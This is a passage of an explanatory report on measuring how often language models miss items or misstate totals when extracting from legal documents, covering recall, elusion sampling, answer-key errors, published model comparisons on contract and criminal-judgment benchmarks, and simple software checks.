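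However, misses are seldom independent. If a system misses 40 of the 2,000 items in 100 judgments with 20 items each, its recall is 98%, but its complete-document rate can be anything from 60%, when the misses fall in 40 different judgments, to 98%, when they all fall in two.

| How the 40 misses fall | Complete documents |
|---|---:|
| One in each of 40 judgments | 60% |
| Independently | About 67% |
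| All 20 items in each of two judgments | 98% |

An unreadable scan or a length limit can remove many items from one document, which moves the result towards the bottom row. A system that regularly drops the last item in a list would be closer to the top row. The calculation with 0.98²⁰ is therefore a useful warning, but a tester who has the documents should count the complete ones.

### Scoring a total

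For an aggregated total, the simplest measure is exact match, the share of totals that are right to the last yuan. Another is relative error:

relative error = |reported total − correct total| / correct total

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a total that is too high can't cancel one that is too low. The third measure is the threshold-crossing rate, the share of cases in which the reported total and the correct one lie on different sides of a legal line. The table takes up the power bank and laptop cases again, with the line at 2,000 yuan, and adds two more:

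| Correct total (yuan) | Reported total (yuan) | Exact match | Relative error | Crosses the line |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 2,100 | 1,970 | No | 6.2% | Yes |
| 3,400 | 3,390 | No | 0.3% | No |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes | 0% | No |
| 20,000 | 11,000 | No | 45% | No |

The exact-match rate is 25%, the average relative error is 12.9% and the threshold-crossing rate is 25%.

Exact match suits totals that go straight into an indictment or a payment order, where any wrong digit is a mistake. It is too strict for an auditor who wants to know roughly which of several hundred complaints involve the most money. Relative error is better for that, preferably reported as both a median and an average, because one bad case can greatly raise the average. The median relative error here is only 3.2%.

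A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone needs the threshold-crossing rate, which is how often an extracted total falls on the wrong side of a legal threshold. This rate depends heavily on the cases in the test. Even an inaccurate system will do well if nearly all the cases are far from a threshold, so testers should include plenty of cases close to one and report those results separately. It also makes sense to count totals that wrongly fall below the threshold separately from those that wrongly rise above it.

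### Building the answer key

All of these scores depend on the key being right. To build a reliable key, two people usually read each document and list the items without seeing each other's list or the model's output. A third person, ideally a more experienced one, then adjudicates by going back to the document to settle each difference.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend a similar procedure for checking large searches in litigation. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells software for such searches. In their version, lawyers first judge each document without knowing the system's answer. They then review the documents where they and the system disagreed, this time seeing its answer, and log every decision they change.

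The tester should measure how closely the two readers agreed before anyone resolves their disagreements. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Calculating it requires the number of things both readers rejected, but the things in a judgment that are not stolen items can't be counted. *RiCoRecA*, a 2026 paper on labelling cooking recipes, raises this problem and uses F1 instead.

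*BioCause*, a paper on biomedical texts, points out that F1 works because it is the same whichever reader's list serves as the key. Suppose one reader of the invented theft lists all five items and the other lists four of them. With the longer list as the key, recall is 80% and precision is 100%. With the shorter list as the key, the two figures swap, but F1 is still 89%.

Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many items both readers missed. Suppose one reader finds 90 items in a set of judgments, the other finds 80, and 75 are on both lists. The second reader found 75 of the first reader's 90, or 83%. If the second reader finds 83% of all items, the documents contain about 80/0.83, or 96. The two lists together cover 95, so about one item is missing from the key. The number missing is probably higher, because some items, such as those in faint handwriting, are hard for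 both readers.

### When the key is wrong

An error in the answer key can give an incomplete extraction a higher score than a correct one. If the key for the invented theft omits the power bank, a model that finds all five items gets a precision of 80%, while a model that misses only the power bank gets a perfect score.

Redgrave LLP, an American law firm, found such errors in its answer key when it compared two ways of searching about 45,000 documents from a public archive. One was aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from Relativity. The other used a team of 24 reviewers and older software that learns from their decisions. An expert who had not seen either set of results read a random sample to create the answer key. He then reread 151 documents that the AI tool had marked relevant and he had not, with the tool's reasons in front of him, and changed his mind about ten.

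Cameron calculates in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on the study, that the original key missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. The expert first marked 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents as relevant, then added ten, for a total of 83. Cameron also sees a weakness in how the firm found the errors, because the expert didn't recheck his "relevant" decisions in the same way and nobody independent checked whether the tool's reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

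To repair an answer key, someone should check both the items that only the model lists and the items that only the key lists. A second expert should settle disputed items from the document, preferably before reading the model's reasons. The tester should then correct the key and rescore every system on it, because correcting only the errors that one model exposed would favor that model. Rereading some documents where the model and the key agree also helps, because an item missing from both produces no disagreement.

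### Why word overlap is a poor measure

Some researchers avoid item-by-item scoring and compare the wording of the output with that of a reference text. ROUGE is a family of such scores. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts how many single words the two texts share. A reference for the invented theft might be:

"The thief took a mobile phone, a bicycle, a watch, a jacket and a power bank."

This sentence has 16 words. An output with the same wording but no power bank contains 13 of them, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 81%. The output "Stolen goods: handset, bike, wristwatch, coat, portable charger" lists all five items but shares no words with the reference, so its recall is 0%.

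In a longer text, an omission barely affects the score. If the reference is a 300-word summary, leaving out "and a power bank" counts as four missing words, or about 1% of the summary, and giving the total as 1,970 yuan instead of 2,100 counts as one wrong word.

In legal tests, these scores agree only weakly with lawyers' ratings. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), lawyers rated answers to questions about contracts. One of their ratings was for relevance, which included whether the answer left out anything critical. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and this rating was 0.095 on the team's own contracts and 0.210 on a public set, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

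Their alternative is closer to counting items. It splits an answer into points, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then adds any missing points. In one example, an answer about payment terms has two correct points and one irrelevant point, and omits that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. Recall is the number of correct points divided by the number of correct and missing points combined, which is 2/3 here. The resulting scores correlated with the lawyers' ratings at 0.370 and 0.354, better than ROUGE but still modest. A language model does the labelling, so it too can overlook a missing point.

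In legal research, the measure often doesn't suit the task. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) found this problem in many of the 140 papers they reviewed for *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*. Some used simple accuracy to score text that a model had written.

### Sampling what the model left out

Nobody can write a full answer key for a case with a hundred thousand documents. Lawyers who search such collections instead read a random sample of the documents the system discarded and estimate how many relevant ones it missed. They call the share of relevant documents among the discards "elusion".

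Suppose a search finds 4,500 relevant documents and discards 90,000. Lawyers read 1,000 of the discards, chosen at random, and 5 turn out to be relevant:

elusion = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

missed documents = 0.5% × 90,000 = 450

recall = 4,500 / (4,500 + 450) = 91%

The estimate is based on only five documents with errors out of 1,000, and another sample might have contained two or nine. To express this uncertainty, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.16% to 1.16%. If the sampling were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true error rate.

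| | Fewest misses | Best estimate | Most misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elusion | 0.16% | 0.5% | 1.16% |
| Missed documents | 146 | 450 | 1,047 |
| Recall | 97% | 91% | 81% |

A lawyer should therefore report a recall of "91%, with an interval from 81% to 97%". Even this estimate assumes that the lawyers judged every sampled document correctly and that all 4,500 documents on the other side are relevant.

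A smaller sample gives a wider range. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives an example in which a sample of 383 from 100,000 discarded documents contains 5 relevant ones. The resulting range is 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents. In an American case described by the law firm Sidley, the typical sample for such a test was 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

Low elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is easy to mistake for high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The system discards 900,000 documents, and 5% of those are relevant. It has therefore missed 45,000 relevant documents, so its recall is only 55%.

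The recall estimate is least certain when relevant documents are rare. In another of Ahmadia and colleagues' examples, about 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find 10 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents. The estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the 2% as exact, although it also came from a sample. A random sample should contain about 385 relevant documents to estimate recall directly to within five percentage points. If 2% of the documents are relevant, lawyers would have to read more than 19,000 to find that many.

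The measured error rate also depends on which documents are sampled. In the Redgrave study, the team of 24 reviewers ran the standard test on a sample of the documents it had set aside unread, and the test indicated a recall of 100%. The expert's random sample of the whole collection indicated a recall of 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly marked a relevant document as irrelevant, the standard test couldn't detect the mistake, and the software learned from it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have read as well as those set aside unread.

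### When a check finds no errors

A model may still make errors even if a sample of its output contains none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 checks without an error, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about 100 judgments with errors a year in an office that processes 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

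The rule applies only to a sample with no errors. If there is exactly one error in the 300 checks, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they rely on a count of zero adverse effects. The same question applies to extraction errors. A reviewer who checks 300 items listed by a model and finds them all correct has shown that false items are rare, but not whether the model missed any.

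The 300 checks must also be independent. If misses tend to occur in the same judgments, checking 300 items from 15 judgments is closer to making 15 independent checks than 300. Choosing 300 judgments at random and checking each one for completeness avoids this problem but takes much longer.

### A case study of 1,600 documents

The same law firm had earlier tested the AI tool on a real case. Its lawyers Keeling, Mangum and colleagues describe the work in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, and the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) gives the final figures. The firm specialises in electronic evidence and uses such tools for clients, so it isn't a disinterested tester.

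The documents came from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The team first excluded the documents with no text, very little text or too much, which were about 6% of the total. They then drew a sample of 1,600, mostly emails and attachments, covering a mix of people and document types. They wrote instructions for the tool, which they understood to be running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and revised them twice after trial runs on 50 documents. In the first trial, the tool and the original reviewers disagreed about six documents, and the lawyers who settled the conflicts sided with the tool on five.

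For the main test, two lawyers who had led the original review made the answer key. They split the 1,600 documents between them and wrote down reasons for each decision, with instructions not to defer to the tool or the earlier reviewers. Because only one lawyer read each document, the team couldn't measure how often the two agreed.

| The tool's answer | Documents | Relevant according to the key |
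|---|---:|---:|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error, no answer | 16 | 9 |
| All | 1,600 | 559 |

Recall was 469/559, or 83.9%, and precision was 469/554, or 84.7%. If borderline documents count as relevant, recall rises to 96.2%, but precision falls to 58.4% and F1 falls from 84% to 73%. A tester who chose between the two settings by F1 alone would therefore not count borderline documents as relevant, and would miss more than four times as many relevant documents as with the other setting.

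If relevant documents were as common in the excluded 6% as in the sample, recall for the whole collection would be about 79% instead of 84%. The firm compares its result with the 70–75% recall that lawyers widely accept in American document searches. That standard may be reasonable when many emails repeat the same facts, but a list of stolen goods with a quarter of the items missing would be too incomplete to rely on.

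The team also had the tool label documents by issue. For an issue that concerned only 2023, the tool found all 17 relevant documents but wrongly added 76 others, apparently because it couldn't use the dates stored with the files. It also did badly on spreadsheets and forms with checkboxes. Errors like these come in groups, which is another reason not to treat misses as independent.

The issue scores should be read with caution. For one issue, the published counts of 64 correct labels, 36 false ones and 8 missed give a recall of 89% and a precision of 64%, but the table in Journal of Technology Law & Policy roughly swaps these two percentages. The lawyers checked only the documents on which the tool and the original reviewers disagreed, so a label that both had missed didn't count as a miss.

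### Relevance is easier to measure than extraction

In a relevance test, the tool gives one answer per document. A lawyer can mark each answer right or wrong, and someone can sample the documents the tool rejected. In extraction, a document may contain one item or fifty, and the tester doesn't know how many until somebody has read it.

Recall of 84% for relevant documents also gives no indication of recall for the items inside them. A tool that marks the judgment in the invented theft as relevant gets full marks for that document, but a second tool may miss the power bank when extracting items from the same judgment.

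In extraction, the closest equivalent to a discard pile is the set of pages from which the model extracted nothing. A reviewer could sample those pages, count the missed items and estimate the total missed, as in the example with 90,000 documents. This would catch a skipped page or an unread scan, but not a list that ends one row early, because the page with the missing row also has rows that the model extracted. The sample therefore has to include pages with and without extracted items, and a reviewer has to read each one in full.

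## Do some model families make fewer of these errors?

On almost any single test, some models miss far less than others, but the ranking changes from test to test, and no model family leads on all of them. The comparisons closest to legal review mostly use contracts. None of them tests whether models can list stolen goods and give the total, so they are only indirect evidence about cases like the invented theft.

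### Finding clauses in contracts

In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four proprietary models with 15 open ones, which a law firm can download and run on its own computers. They used 102 contracts from American company filings and asked the models about 41 categories of clause, such as governing law and caps on liability. For each question, the model had to copy the relevant text or answer "no related clause". About 30% of the questions had a relevant clause.

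The paper measures how often a model falsely answers "no related clause" when the contract does contain the clause. This rate must be a share of the questions that have a clause, although the paper describes it as a share of test cases. One model's rate was 30.6%, which as a share of all test cases would mean that it missed every clause in the test.

The rate leaves out the times when a model returned the wrong passage or only part of the right one. Liu and colleagues count a clause as found only if the output covers all of it, so those are misses too. They don't print recall, but it follows from F1 and F2, a similar score that gives recall more weight:

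F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

1 / recall = (5/F2 − 2/F1) / 3

The recall and precision figures in the table are calculated from F1 and F2 scores. For example, GPT-4.1 has an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which gives a recall of 69%.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision | False "no related clause" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.1% | 69% | 60% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 54.0% | 49% | 59% | 11.0% |
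| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 53.0% | 41% | 74% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 62% | 45% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7% | 71% | 38% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.8% | 31% | 13% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini found about the same share of the clauses, but GPT-4.1's F1 is 14 points higher because Gemini had lower precision. Gemini returned text for nearly half of the questions that had no relevant clause, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4.1. When Gemini missed a clause, it almost always returned a different passage or an incomplete one, which may still send a reviewer to the right page. An office with time to discard false items could reasonably prefer Gemini to the four models in the table that have a higher F1 but lower recall.

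Gemma 3 4B hardly ever answers "no", so a low rate of false "no" answers is expected. Liu and colleagues call its rate of zero impressive, but the model returned text for about 85% of the questions with no relevant clause. It also fully covered only 31% of the clauses that did exist.

Scores also varied widely by category. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 for the governing law and the parties, but close to zero for uncapped liability and jointly owned intellectual property. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to what to buy now.

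### Errors planted in contracts

Other tests measure whether a checker finds errors deliberately planted in a document. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) made more than 7,500 altered contracts for *Better Call CLAUSE*. Some changes conflict with the law, while others make the contract contradict itself. They then asked four models whether a contract contained a problem. The table gives the results for omissions that left a contract inconsistent, in the part of the test with the longer commercial contracts.

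| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 49.6% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.1% | 48.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5% | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.7% | 36.9% | 42.0% |

Although it appears to be well ahead of the other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly lower F1 than a program that answered "yes" every time would get. The scores imply that about half of the contracts in this test had a planted error, so that program would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 49% and an F1 of about 66%. A model can therefore get high recall without being useful, by flagging nearly every contract.

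When models had to point out the errors, adding a worked example to the instruction reduced the share they missed but raised the share of false findings. Gemini 2.0 Flash located errors best, but it had written them, which may have given it an advantage.

*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do the final check of a contract before signing, which lawyers call scrubbing. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts with misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. The score is macro average recall, the share of errors a model finds, averaged across kinds of error so that rare kinds count as much as common ones. The abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, reports that only one model scored above 0.60, while the abstract of the August 2026 version reports that only one reached 0.75. The team may have added newer models or changed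 the scoring, but neither abstract explains the difference.

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report scores for competing models and one built by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and software. Several members of the team work for the company. They describe the test as 44 contracts with 3,014 items. The table also includes scores on LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, and on a test from the legal software company Harvey, in which models work as agents on longer assignments.

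| Model | ContractScrub | LegalBench | Harvey's agent test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 81.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 84.3 | 55.5 |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 56.3 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.9 | 78.8 | 70.6 |

Thomson Reuters has an interest in these results, though its own model came fourth on ContractScrub. Gemini ranked first of the six models on LegalBench but last on Harvey's test. The six models' scores span almost 25 points on ContractScrub but less than six on LegalBench, so a buyer who looked only at LegalBench would conclude that the choice of model hardly mattered.

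### Errors planted in Chinese criminal judgments

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to legal inspection. It uses 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some with planted errors such as the wrong charge, a missing charge, or a prison term or fine outside the legal limits. Fourteen models had to detect whether a judgment contained an error, name the kind of error and correct it. The scores here are macro F1, which averages the F1 of each possible answer.

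| Model | Detecting an error | Correcting it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | 88.0% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 73.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9% | 44.5% |
| Farui-Plus (legal model) | 47.3% | 41.3% |
| LawLLM-7B (legal model) | 25.0% | 31.2% |

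The larger Chinese models did much better than GPT-5.1 at correcting errors. They were probably trained on more Chinese legal text, but the test can't separate the effect of that from other differences between the models. At detecting errors, GPT-5.1 beat DeepSeek with reasoning off and lost narrowly to the small Qwen3-14B.

Models did worst on fines that the law sets as a multiple of the amount involved. A model needs the right amount to check such a fine, so this part of the test comes closest to measuring how well models find aggregated totals. The test excluded every case with more than one defendant, where it is harder to work out who is responsible for which amount.

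On a sample of 150 judgments, people scored 70.1% for correcting errors and Qwen3-Max scored 53.8%. The models scored higher for naming the kind of error than for detecting one, but the naming scores are inflated because Li and colleagues left out outputs that their software couldn't read.

### Results for newer models

A search in early December 2026 found no results on legal extraction or review for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Scores for earlier models in the same families don't reliably show how well these would do, because a newer version doesn't always do better on a particular legal task.

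The most useful recent comparison is *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 123 contracts. For each contract, the model had to decide whether 17 statements were supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Although this task is classification rather than extraction, a model can still miss an item by answering "not mentioned" when the contract supports or contradicts the statement. The last column shows how many of 30 selected questions each model answered correctly all 12 times.

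| Model | Accuracy | Always right, of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.2% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 22 |

The top five models scored within 1.4 points of one another, and their 95% intervals overlap. GPT-6 Astra is the newest of the GPT models here but scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Terra. Astra also cost about 68 times as much per contract as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

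Inspectorates often can't send confidential files to an outside company, so Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open models on the same 123 contracts. Gemma 4 26B did best, with 81.2% accuracy. A much smaller model trained on labelled contracts scored 86.9%, higher than any score in the table, although the two teams average their scores differently. The small model was worse than Gemma at spotting contradictions, and it needs labelled examples, which most inspectorates don't have.

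The report by Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters includes a comparison of ten models, three of them recent open Chinese models, by average score on six contract tests. Kimi K3 scored highest of the ten at 77.2, GLM-5.2 scored 73.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest at 68.3. "Chinese open models" is therefore not a useful category for choosing a model.

Fewer results cover actual extraction. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested models on companies' share offering documents in which human readers had marked claims, and measured how many of those claims each model found. Gemma 4 31B had higher recall than GPT-6 Luna in all five categories of claim, by 8 to 13 points. Luna was better at sorting the claims in three of the five categories. Share offering documents are not case documents, and without precision figures it is unclear how much of Gemma's lead came from returning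 more text.

*ExtractBench Pro* (2026) covers general documents and includes coding agents running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On very long single pages, the best agent scored only 27.7% at showing where in the document its values came from. A legal reviewer needs those locations to check an item list.

Some other recent figures come from testers with a stake in the result, or from a model grading its own work. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8% of the points on a checklist for reviewing Japanese contracts, but Opus 5.5 was also the grader. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) compares the company's own product with 11 models and uses a language model as the judge. The companies Crosby and micro1 tested models on contract negotiation. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall and Claude Fable 5 was best at small, precise edits, but editing a clause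 is a different skill from finding every clause.

### What a family name combines

Two models from different families usually also differ in size, reasoning training, language, legal training, version and the software around them. In the LexPro-1.0 tests, for example, the "DeepSeek" models were Qwen and Llama models with extra training. To learn what causes a difference in results, a tester has to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Some published tests include pairs of models that come close to this.

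| What changed | Models | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Size | Qwen3, 8B to 14B | Detecting errors in judgments | 62.9% | 83.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Size | Qwen3, 8B to 14B | F1, contract clauses | 53.0% | 47.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| Reasoning turned on | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Detecting errors in judgments | 73.3% | 83.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Reasoning turned on | Qwen3 14B | F1, contract clauses | 47.3% | 38.7% | Liu and colleagues |
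| Compressed to save memory | Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | F1, contract clauses | 54.0% | 18.7% | Liu and colleagues |

Larger models are usually more accurate, but not always. Baratov and colleagues found that accuracy rose with each step up in size within the Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Qwen3.5 families. Part of the gain at the last step for Gemma and Qwen may come from reasoning, which the team turned on only for models with more than 20 billion parameters.

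Reasoning helped DeepSeek with judgments, where the model has to work out whether a sentence fits the facts. On contract clauses, where the model mainly has to copy text, reasoning lowered F1 in four of five Qwen3 pairs. The exception was the standard 8B model, which rose from 53.0% to 54.0% in Liu and colleagues' table, although their text says it got worse. Reasoning reduced the false "no related clause" rate in all five pairs, so it may still suit an office most concerned about missed items.

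The effect of legal training is unclear. Thomson 1.0 Large started as Qwen3.5 397B, and the extra training raised its ContractScrub score from 40.9 to 56.3. But an intermediate version called Snowdon had already reached 55.4 after a first stage meant to change the model's values, not to teach it law. That stage took about 210 hours of processor time, compared with almost 88,000 for the rest. In the smaller version, the score fell from 39.6 to 38.5 after the first stage, then rose to 44.6 after the second. With only 44 contracts, chance could explain some of these differences. The legal models in *AR-BENCH* did badly, but they differ from the general models in so many ways that their scores don't show whether legal training helped or hurt.

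The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. *LLM-Orchestrated Iterative Retrieval for Contract Clause Extraction*, a thesis from Delft, changed only the way the system searched a contract. When GPT-5 mini could search repeatedly instead of once, its F1 for matching words rose from 0.314 to 0.538.

In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on Chinese legal questions in three agent frameworks, the programs that let a model plan and use tools. Many of the questions were chosen because other models had failed on them. With one framework, GPT-5.4 made an error in planning, memory or tool use in 46% of runs, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With another, the rates were 67% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Gemini. GPT-5.4's rate of mistakes about the law itself was about 90% in all three frameworks.

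None of these comparisons isolates the effect of language, because none uses the same case documents and questions in two languages. They also don't isolate the effect of model version, because a new release usually changes the size, training data and reasoning at once.

### Why the order changes

Models rank differently on different tasks because the tasks require different abilities. Copying the name of a governing law requires finding one correct passage, while checking a contract's defined terms means comparing every use of a term with its definition. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) found that models' strengths differed even between finding faulty clauses and rewriting them, and recommends testing the two separately.

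How models rank also depends on how a test weighs missed items against false ones. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) examined a contract model set to favor recall. The model found 82.2% of the relevant passages, but its precision was 8.2%, so a reviewer would have to read about 11 wrong passages for every right one. This model would rank high on recall and very low on F1.

The mix of answers had a similar effect in Zhang and colleagues' test. On 93 further contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 85% of the time when the contract didn't mention something and 66% when the contract contradicted the statement. Jev, a cheap system that picks from fixed answers, scored 60% and 92% respectively. A test with more contradictions would favor Jev, but the exact figures are uncertain because this test had only 13.

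A single run can also hide how consistently a model answers. Zhang and colleagues asked each of the 30 selected questions in four ways, three times each way. Jev got 286 of the 360 answers right and Qwen3.5-9B got 285. But Jev answered 23 questions correctly all 12 times, while Qwen did so for only 18. Anyone running Qwen once would therefore get a similar score, but it would be harder to predict which questions it got wrong.

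Small changes in the request also changed the models' answers. When the team moved the selected question from first to last in the list of requested answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 12 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only two. In another comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's total score stayed the same even though seven of its 90 answers changed. Three went from wrong to right, three went from right to wrong, and one went from one wrong answer to another.

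A model can give the same wrong answer every time. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 of the 30 questions, but six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on only 25 questions, and one of those answers was wrong. Repeated runs can reveal intermittent errors, but finding consistent ones requires an answer key.

### Comparing two models on one's own documents

Because published rankings transfer so poorly, an office should test the models it is considering on its own files. To compare two models, it should run both on the same documents, with the same converted text, instructions and software. It should then count, for each model, the documents where that model missed something and the other did not.

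Suppose an office tries models A and B on 100 judgments. A extracts every item from 83 of them and B from 91. These complete-document rates can arise in different ways:

| Only A missed an item | Only B missed an item | Both missed an item | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0 | 9 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 3 | 6 | 6% |
| 17 | 9 | 0 | 17% |

Documents where both models succeed or both fail don't help to choose between them. If the models were equally reliable, each remaining document would be like a coin toss, equally likely to count against A or B. The last column is the chance that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven, in either direction. For the middle row, there are 14 tosses:

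chance = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ = 5.7%

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get zero, one, two or three documents on one side. Statisticians call this calculation the exact McNemar test. In the first row, the result strongly favors B. In the last row, the office has little reason to prefer B, even though the two rates are the same as in the first row. If the models differ on only five documents, two equally good models would still produce a five-to-none split 6% of the time, so a small trial may not show which model is better.

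The office should run each model several times and decide beforehand how to combine the runs, for example by counting a document as incomplete if any of three runs missed an item. Running a model three times on 100 judgments still tests it on only 100 judgments. An output that the software can't read should count as a failure. The office should also keep separate paired counts of false items and of totals on the wrong side of a legal threshold, because the model that misses fewer items may make more of these errors.

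Someone should then read the documents where only one model erred. If all 11 of A's misses in the middle row were in files of several hundred pages, and the office mostly handles short judgments, A could still be the better choice for most of its work.

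## Can software or a second model catch the errors?

Any model an office chooses will miss some items and get some totals wrong. Ordinary code can catch some of these errors cheaply. A second model can catch more, but it is worst at catching omissions.

### Checks that need no model

A program can add up the rows in an item list and compare the sum with the model's total and the total stated in the document. It can also flag duplicate rows and check that each amount has a unit and falls in a plausible range. If the model has to supply a quotation for every item, the program can search the document for each quotation and check that the amount in it matches the row.

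The table applies these checks to the five-item case, assuming that the judgment states the total of 2,100 yuan.

| Error in the output | Reported total (yuan) | Recomputed sum | Stated total | Units and ranges | Duplicates | Quotation |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power bank missed | 1,970 | – | Found | – | – | – |
| Slip in addition | 2,000 | Found | Found | – | – | – |
| Phone listed twice | 2,960 | – | Found | – | Found | – |
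| Bicycle entered at 450 instead of 540 | 2,010 | – | Found | – | – | Found |
| Phone entered in units of 10,000 yuan | 8,601,240 | – | Found | Found | – | Found |
| Camera worth 600 added | 2,700 | – | Found | – | – | Found |
| Repair bill listed instead of watch and jacket | 2,100 | – | – | – | – | – |

Recomputing the sum finds only the addition error, which can't happen if code does the adding. Comparing the result with the total stated in the judgment is the most useful check, but many judgments don't state one. Without it, no check in the table finds the missed power bank.

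The quotation check catches the camera because no sentence in the judgment mentions one. It misses the power bank because an omitted item has no row to check. It also accepts a real quotation that doesn't support the item, so the repair bill passes because the judgment mentions 570 yuan.

A program can also help by searching in the other direction, listing every amount in the judgment and crossing off those in the output. If the output omits the power bank, the amounts left over are 130, 570 and 2,100, and a reviewer can quickly see that one is a stolen item, one is the repair and one is the total. This only works for items with their own amounts, so it wouldn't reveal an overlooked surrender. In a file of several hundred pages, there could also be hundreds of leftover amounts.

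### Asking a model what is missing

A second model seems well suited to finding omissions because it can read for meaning, which a simple program can't. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very easy version of this task. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Original and copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

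Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was best at finding removed lines, with an average F1 of 71.2%, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4.1 and 30.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96.0% on numbers but only 40.0% on code, which was still the highest score on code. By contrast, the three models tested on finding inserted foreign lines scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

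Fu and colleagues think the cause lies in attention, which is how a model weights earlier word fragments. The model can give weight to the fragments of an inserted line, but a removed line leaves no fragments to weight. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something.

| Model | F1, gaps unmarked | F1, gaps marked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
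| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

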